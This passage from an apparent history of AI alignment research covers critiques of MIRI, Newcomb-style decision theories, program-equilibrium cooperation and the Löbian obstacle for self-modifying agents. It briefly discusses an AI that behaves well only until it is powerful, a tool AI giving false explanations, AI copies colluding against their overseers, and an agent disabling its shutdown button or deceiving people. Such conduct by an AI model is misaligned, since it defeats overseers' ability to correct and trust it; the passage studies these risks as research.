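2. Human values are fragile, so an AI that shares them only roughly may soon stop respecting them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
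4. Unless the AI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values had changed a great deal over time, which suggests that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible only after an AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, because the proof would depend on current physics and on a mathematical definition of safety that nobody had. He proposed building simple systems first, such as "artificial toddlers", and studying their ethics by experiment.

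The first premise is also less relevant than it looks, because nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress has held up so far, and most AI safety research now consists of experiments on existing systems, as he recommended. But his method assumes that researchers can learn from weak systems how stronger ones will behave. If an AI might behave well only until it is powerful, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, experiments on weak systems won't be enough to establish how it will behave later.

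Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) resumed the argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, beginning with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. In 2010, Goertzel had named Bostrom as one of several well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers.

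### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in a post on *LessWrong* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, but he thought the institute's approach would most likely make no difference, and that if it did, it was more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it.

Karnofsky first objected that nobody could test a theory of friendliness before the world's safety depended on it. He would put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AI, produced what it thought was an airtight argument that the AI was friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't correct them along the way.

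Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, the "tool". Both a tool and an "agent" work out which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays it with an explanation. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky argued that people could use a very capable tool to study safety before they built any agent, which would make earlier theories of friendliness obsolete. More generally, he put the chance that the institute's idea of friendliness would turn out irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%.

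Yudkowsky replied that a tool would need almost as much care as an agent. A program that chooses what to tell people has to rate the possible answers. Suppose it looks for the cheapest way to get rid of a patient's disease and rates answers by how accurately the patient will foresee the result. It might tell the patient that death is certain. If the patient commits suicide, the disease is gone, the cost is zero and the forecast was correct. If the program is rated on the outcome alone, it may do better by giving false explanations. People often can't check the explanation anyway. For example, a chess program may choose a move by searching through billions of positions.

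Yudkowsky added that much software already acts without asking anyone, including trading programs and the systems that stop cars from skidding. Muehlhauser argued that because agents are more useful than tools, somebody would build one even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools. Karnofsky had anticipated this point, and thought a team reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not slow down to apply the institute's theory.

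Each side has been partly right. Companies first offered language models mainly as programs that answer questions, and people use them to help with safety research, as Karnofsky expected. But companies soon turned the same models into agents, because customers wanted them to do work as well as give advice.

In the rest of the post, Karnofsky discussed the institute itself, where he saw few impressive achievements or endorsements. In 2011 he had suggested that it test its insights by developing something harmless and useful, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff had answered that knowledge of how to build general AI could be dangerous if it spread. He also thought that people at the institute believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational, so when they failed to persuade someone, they tended to blame that person's reasoning. They seemed to spend most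 of their time on activities other than AI or the theory of friendliness.

Karnofsky was also troubled that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund for later use, since withholding it would give the institute a reason to improve.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints about past competence were generally correct, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favour. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser said that two former employees had taken the money, that courts had ordered them to repay all of it, and that several people now checked the accounts. He admitted that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He explained that it had concentrated on building a community because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a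 year and a pool of exceptional mathematicians to choose from.

His answer about rationality was weaker. He argued that being rational only slightly improves a person's chance of success, so a lack of famous achievements proves little. That may be true, but it gave donors no reason to think the institute's judgement was better than other people's. Muehlhauser conceded that its members, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

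### The change of course

Some of the changes that followed Karnofsky's post had begun before it. The 2011 plan had proposed moving rationality training to a separate organisation, which became CFAR, and publishing audited accounts. In December 2012 Singularity University, a private education company, bought the Summit. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team". MIRI (2013) explained that the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal so that people wouldn't confuse it with the buyer.

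Muehlhauser announced in the newsletter that the years of building a movement were over, and called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The research would be mathematical. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others had spent a week working together on a single problem, partly to find out how large a team should be and whether such problems were tractable. They produced a result they considered worth one to three papers.

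After months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) decided to spend less effort on public outreach and to put the mathematics of friendly AI first. One attraction was that mathematicians responded faster than academics ever had to work in philosophy and forecasting. Muehlhauser, in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on the first result within hours of the draft's publication.

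As a result, 11 of the 22 items on the 2013 publication list are about mathematical logic or decision theory. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that it released about as much research on friendly AI that year as in all earlier years together. But the first aim of the 2011 plan, to state the open problems clearly, was still unfinished. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a number of these problems as quickly as possible, perhaps starting with a draft on Facebook.

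MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) leaves most work on forecasting and strategy to FHI and, if they hired researchers, to newer groups at Cambridge and MIT. Mathematics suited a small institute better, and it provided some of the outside testing that Karnofsky had asked for, because any competent mathematician can check a proof. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem applies to the AI that people will build, which was the question behind his first objection.

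## Decision theories for agents that can be predicted or copied, 2009 to 2026

Decision theory was part of the mathematics that MIRI prioritised in 2013, and people around the institute had been reworking it since 2009. Until then they had mostly used it to decide how people should spend money and effort. Now they wanted a rule that a machine could follow, even when choosing how to rewrite itself. Maximising expected utility was the obvious candidate, but it requires the probability of each outcome given an act. Philosophers had disagreed for forty years about what "given" means when somebody has predicted the act.

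### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected the agent to take box B alone.

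Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence, and recommends the act that one would be happiest to learn one had done. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter. The choice can't change what is already in box B. If the probability that it is full is *p*, box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A causal agent therefore takes both. The predictor foresees this, so causal agents usually get $1,000.

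Causal decision theory does better in a similar-looking case from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010). A certain gene makes people like chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate slightly, from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with 15% of non-chewers. An evidential agent gives up gum because chewing would be evidence of having the gene, and so loses the protection. Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that an agent who notices a craving for gum already has that evidence, so chewing adds nothing to it. But they believe the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

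Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which an agent would take one box and chew the gum. He argued that the two cases differ even for a causal agent. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a causal agent would bind itself to take one box, because that would cause her to put the million in that box. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, because avoiding gum wouldn't change its genes.

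### Why an AI would face such problems

People seldom meet a predictor this reliable. A program is easier to copy and to predict, because anyone who has its code and inputs can run it and see what it does. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a game between an agent and a twin who reasons in exactly the same way. Each can cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

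Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so two agents that follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1,000 each. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. The scenario is realistic for two copies of one program with the same input.

Suppose an AI follows causal decision theory, can edit its own code, and expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. It would rewrite itself today to take one box, since the rewriting comes before the prediction and causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky calls a decision rule "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it would prefer a different one. A self-improving AI might soon discard such a rule, so the rule its builders installed would be a poor guide to its later behavior.

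The rewritten rule would also be odd. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal agent has no reason to change how it treats predictions already made, so it would take one box from a predictor who examined it after the rewrite and both boxes from one who examined it before.

An agent's wish to adopt a different decision rule doesn't always show that its current rule is bad. For example, if a powerful being rewarded agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, a sensible agent would rewrite itself to do so. Yudkowsky therefore considers only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. He thinks Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Causal theorists reply that taking one box is itself irrational, so the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

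### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky summed up his *timeless decision theory* in a 2009 blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor is like the second calculator, because she works out the same decision as the agent. The agent therefore asks what would happen if this computation produced "one box", both in its own case and in the predictor's model of it. The gene for abscesses doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the agent treats it as fixed and chews the gum.

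Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed *updateless decision theory* after giving up hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines an AI that knows its own source code *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and observations, and must choose an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S* in one or more places. The AI works out how that program would run if *S* gave each possible output on *X*, and picks the output with the best results. Unlike an ordinary agent, it doesn't first use *X* to rule out possible worlds.

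Dai soon corrected the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose one copy of a program sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2. Each must name the letter A or B, and they win a prize if the letters differ. If each copy works out its own answer separately, both may say A. An agent that chooses a policy can settle on "A if I see 1, B if I see 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

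EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* runs over the possible histories of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of that history.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward in 2017, states these ideas in the language of causal diagrams. In such a diagram, do(*v* = *a*) means setting the variable *v* to *a* by hand and recalculating only what depends on it. If V is the agent's utility, *x* is what it has observed and *F* is its decision function, then the theories choose the *a* that maximises:

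- Evidential: E(V | act = *a*, *x*)
- Causal: E(V | do(act = *a*), *x*)
- Functional: E(V | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

In FDT, the observation *x* only determines which output of the function the agent is choosing, and doesn't change any probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and this version is very close to Dai's theory. The main difference is that FDT uses a diagram to show what depends on the agent's decision, while Dai leaves this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module.

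The theories give these answers in the two cases above and in a bet on a coin toss:

| Theory | What it evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum | Bet on a past coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The act, as news | One box | Abstain | Refuse |
| Causal | The act, as a cause | Both boxes | Chew | Refuse |
| Timeless | The output of a computation | One box | Chew | Unclear |
| Updateless | A policy for all inputs | One box | Chew | Pay |
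| Functional | The output of a decision function, or a policy | One box | Chew | Pay |

### A bet on a coin that has already landed

The bet comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You hadn't heard of the offer before the toss, and it will never be repeated.

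An agent that updates on the result knows that the coin landed tails. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing, so it refuses. An agent that doesn't update compares policies as they looked before the toss:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

In counterfactual mugging, causal and evential agents refuse to pay when Omega asks, though they would have agreed to beforehand. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this gives them a reason to modify themselves, which is risky. An updateless agent pays and has no such reason. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, timeless decision theory's answer seems undefined for a single bet, though Yudkowsky argued for paying if the bet recurs.

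An agent that never updates can still learn from experience. In Dai's example, an AI watches someone draw balls without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls, and before each draw it gives the probability that the ball will be red. The best policy gives 1/2 for the first ball and, if that is red, 4/9 for the second, just as ordinary updating would. The two approaches lead to different choices only when what the agent does after one observation affects what happens in a world where it observes something else.

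One reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *p*, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Another reader answered that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is much less likely to exist. That answer seems to rely on the updating that the theory rules out, unless the policy is taken to cover only situations in which Omega appears. An agent that doesn't update therefore depends heavily on its initial probabilities, including those it assigns to beings it will never meet.

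The same approach looks more sensible in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, which the hitchhiker can pay only after reaching the city. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise to pay is sincere. Suppose dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who wouldn't loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The driver usually leaves causal and evidential agents behind, because they would see no reason to pay once they were safely in the city, but usually rescues an FDT agent, who would pay.

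### Programs that read each other's code

The game with the twin is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In the 1980s, the game theorists J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Such a program cannot be exploited by a defector, but adding an irrelevant comment to one of two copies makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

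*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, using a standard system of arithmetic that can also describe programs. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

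What FairBot does against another FairBot is less obvious, because each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the question. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem states:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

One might expect a system to accept "if I can prove P, then P is true" for every P. Löb showed that it can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof goes roughly as follows:

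1. Construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then P". (Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves.)
2. If the system could prove L, it could also prove □L, by checking the proof. L and □L together give P. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption it proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just what L means. The system has therefore proved L, and so it can prove □L.
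5. From L and □L, it proves P.

Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the way the programs work, □A → B and □B → A. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part, so

□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. By the same argument, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect would defect against its own copy.

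FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different languages. They also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could safely defect against it. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra proof requires a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that the original system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a program that would be the best possible in some useful sense, but ran into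 several obstacles.

These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so a program that stops searching after enough steps can also cooperate with its copy. Simulation can also work if a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind and programs that search for proofs can cooperate with each other.

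### What would happen if the program did something else

A program that always gives the same output for the same input can give only one answer to a decision problem. To choose, it has to consider what would happen if it gave another answer, even though giving another answer is mathematically impossible. This is a little like asking what the world would be like if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,000. Yudkowsky thought this difficulty caused most of the confusion about Newcomb's problem. He answered that an agent can consider all its imagined outputs without contradiction because it doesn't yet know which ones are impossible.

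The 5-and-10 problem shows why this isn't enough. An agent that relies on proofs may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". The agent takes the five if it can prove P, and otherwise takes the ten. This rule looks harmless because the second half of P seems plainly false.

But if the agent can prove P, it takes the five, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, the agent can prove P, and it takes the $5 instead of the $10.

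One remedy is to add a rule that the agent must immediately do anything it can prove it won't do. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the ten, it would take the ten, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof. For an idealised agent with unlimited time to search for proofs, this rule blocks the bad argument, but it doesn't give a general way to work out what would follow from a different choice.

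In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that researchers need a better decision theory to align AI with human interests, and they name reasoning about what would follow from something impossible as a promising research subject. Functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't explain how to do this reasoning. It needs a diagram of everything that depends on the agent's decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to construct one from observation, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also point out that mathematicians often reason about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, although either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. But mathematicians usually do this before they know which is impossible, and they accept any valid deduction from the conjecture, including a contradiction, whereas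 an FDT agent has to exclude some deductions.

### The philosophers' objections

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. One of the referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, had recommended major revisions, and published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected similar earlier theories and treated its rivals superficially. He also raised the problem of impossible suppositions. If they work as they do in mathematics, where anything follows from a false statement, then it is true both that box B would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes and that it would hold a million.

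Schwarz also objects to what FDT recommends. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and refusing cannot change that. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

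An FDT agent sometimes pays blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold information whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000, and targets only agents she expects to pay. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. If she wrongly targets 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so an FDT agent pays.

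Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Those who refuse do better only if the comparison includes everyone the blackmailer left alone. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should make the wider comparison. This concession is substantial because people trying to build a safe AI are in the engineer's position.

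Schwarz adds that the engineer could get similar results by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in to blackmail, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate. This might suit a designer who is free to choose the agent's goals, but it is less useful to one who needs an AI to pursue a particular goal faithfully, since pride might lead the AI to sacrifice that goal.

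Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do worse over a whole life. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists. A reader objected that the troublesome cases are logically impossible if the predictions are perfect. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictions to be only reliable.

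MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) gives a more extreme example. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill you. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and would have left it out if she had expected you to take the left. She errs only once in 10²⁴ cases. If your life is worth $1,000,000 to you, a policy of always taking the left-hand box costs 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average, while always taking the right-hand box costs $100. Under FDT, you should therefore take the left-hand box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

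A defender can say that such a policy saves $100 in almost every case, and that you would almost certainly never see the bomb. In MacAskill's example, though, you know that you are the exception. But the hitchhiker who has reached the city also knows that he will gain nothing more by paying, and many people think he should pay. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but rejects the policy in the bomb case has to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing out that the hitchhiker owes the driver.

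A reader pointed Schwarz to another reply, that you might be a simulation the predictor is running to find out what the real you would do. Schwarz was sure that he was real, but a program has less reason to be sure, since a predictor can run an exact copy of it on the same input. The reply is therefore stronger for an AI than for a person, but only if the predictor works by detailed simulation.

MacAskill also argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate. A predictor might run an agent's program, reason from a rough model of it, or use statistics on similar agents. An FDT agent takes one box in the first case and may take both in the last, but no clear line separates a rough model of a decision from a mere correlation with it. This difficulty is easy to miss in the calculator analogy, because everyone agrees which sum the calculators are doing.

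An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating FDT as a theory about commitment. Both sides could then be right, because the causal theorist would be explaining what to do now, while FDT would be about what kind of agent to be. This would leave open whether an agent that had made no commitment should act as if it had.

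### Acceptance and later work

FDT did reach a leading philosophy journal in May 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The title refers to an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, only to find that Death had an appointment with him there. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death predicts perfectly where the man will be, and fleeing costs $1,000. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city it expects to be in, the other looks safer. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find it anywhere, so it stays in Damascus and saves the money.

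Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal agent wouldn't pay even $1 to base its choice on a truly random coin, which would give it a 50% chance of escaping, because it evaluates its choices as if it already had at least that chance. Schwarz says most causal theorists wouldn't accept that their theory goes wrong in cases like this. Publication made FDT a recognised competitor, but philosophers have not agreed that it is correct.

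In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between agents that follow different theories, and argued that FDT's advantage extends to more ordinary games. Such a test can show how well a theory does on the chosen problems, but not which problems a fair comparison should include.

Work on programs that read each other's code has spread further, perhaps because it doesn't require settling what rationality is. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation in a study of AI agents that respond to one another's strategies. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs. The best models scored over 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. In a population of models with cooperative, deceptive or purely selfish aims, the programs settled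 close to a Nash equilibrium. These results show that models can analyse an opponent's program, but they don't show which decision theory, if any, describes the models' own choices.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs that search for proofs of limited length. They also settled an open question about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. They also gave each program only partial information about its opponent, and in their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation.

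Barasz and colleagues wanted programs to cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues treat such cooperation as a possible danger, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that can predict each other might cooperate against their overseers. They suggest that designers control how much AI agents can learn about each other. Nobody can yet prove what a large neural network will do by reading its code, so the theorems don't apply directly to today's models. But companies run many copies of the same model, and one copy may be able to guess what another will do without a proof.

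## The mathematics of agents that modify themselves, 2013 to 2026

An AI that builds its own successor can read all of the successor's code and must decide whether to trust it. It can't work out what a cleverer successor would do in every situation, because if it could, it would be just as clever itself. Similarly, IBM's engineers couldn't predict Deep Blue's chess moves, or they could have played like world champions themselves, but they had good reason to expect it to win.

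MIRI called this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection", after Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion serves human interests. People may design only the first AI in a series, so the outcome would depend on how well that AI judges its successors.

### The Löbian obstacle

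Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would approve a successor with the same design, much as identical tiles can cover a floor. Their agent is as cautious as possible and acts only on proof:

1. The agent has a goal G and a formal system T, such as ordinary arithmetic, in which it proves things. It takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G.
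2. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster.
3. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it can read the successor's code. It can therefore prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
4. To approve the successor, the agent still has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G". For every b, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
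5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can already prove that every b leads to G. If T could prove that, any action at all would do.

A human mathematician would accept step 4 because she believes that whatever her axioms prove is true. That belief isn't one of the axioms, so an agent that accepts nothing without proof can't use it. The agent can't avoid this problem by leaving its code alone. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) treats that as choosing a successor identical to the present agent.

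An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. An agent that starts from T₁₀₀₀ reaches the same point after a thousand rewrites. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although the rewrites were meant to make the agent more capable.

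### Too much trust

If T were given the missing assumption about itself, then by Löb's theorem it would prove everything, including that the worst possible action achieves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the danger with an informal example. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each minute, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice a minute later with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Waiting therefore seems safe. The agent reasons the same way every minute and never presses the button.

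They call this the "procrastination paradox". An agent that uses only ordinary set theory can't trust its later self, so it presses the button at once. In this case, the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from acting on a bad argument. A good fix for the obstacle has to let an agent approve sensible rewrites without letting it put off the task forever.

The difficulty remains when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. Christiano and others had developed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can describe its own probabilities to within a tiny error. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox recurs in this system in almost the same form. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives it for a series of agents that each predict what the later ones will do. An agent has to press the button only if it is less than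 certain that a later one will. If all the agents are certain, none has to press it, and their beliefs are consistent with one another.

Some readers of the post doubted that this mattered, because in a finite universe there is a last agent and it would have to press the button. Another answered that people can see at once, even in the infinite case, that somebody has to press it, so a theory that doesn't account for this is an incomplete description of human reasoning. One possible remedy is to make pressing the button worth less the longer the agent waits. If pressing it after *t* minutes is worth 0.9ᵗ, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses now. But this requires the distant future to count for very little. Someone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that most of what matters lies in that future may not want to give an AI such a goal.

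Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising repair, an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, so the rewriting never has to stop. The trust covers only claims of the form "for every number *n*, this holds up to step *n*", where a computer can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if a computer can simulate the world, but "somebody eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite wait rules out a later press. They extend the method to goals that add up rewards over time, provided later rewards count for less. If each step has half the weight of the one before, everything after the tenth step makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so a finite calculation can get as close to the total as one likes.

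Another approach is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting it prove theorems for its parent but take no actions of its own. Such a successor would be much like the "tool" that Karnofsky recommended and, like that tool, would be less useful than an AI that can act.

It is also possible to question the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) names three, besides the ability to form sentences about oneself:

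- The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- It believes everything it can prove.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

Most logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and philosophy include all three and become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency and argues that they still describe human-like knowledge reasonably well.

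### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made Vingean reflection part of a larger research programme. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to state good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda deals with reliability, under four headings:

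- **World-models.** How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? And if its goal is to make diamonds, how does it recognise them in a model that describes everything in terms of quantum physics?
- **Decision theory.** How can an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it won't in fact do?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How confident should an agent be about a fact that follows from what it knows, when it hasn't had time to do the calculation?
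- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent trust a successor whose actions it can't predict?

These problems depend on one another. To choose well, an agent needs a model of a world that includes itself and a way to compare its possible actions. It can't compute all the consequences of the model or of an action, so it needs a theory of logical uncertainty for both. It must then apply the same reasoning to its successors, and a mistake there could be permanent.

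The rest of the agenda concerns what happens if the programmers get something wrong. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction. A shutdown button isn't enough to make an agent corrigible, because an agent that prefers working to being off has a reason to disable the button, and one that prefers being off has a reason to press it. Penalising deception isn't enough either, because the agent would still want to mislead people and would look for ways the penalty doesn't cover.

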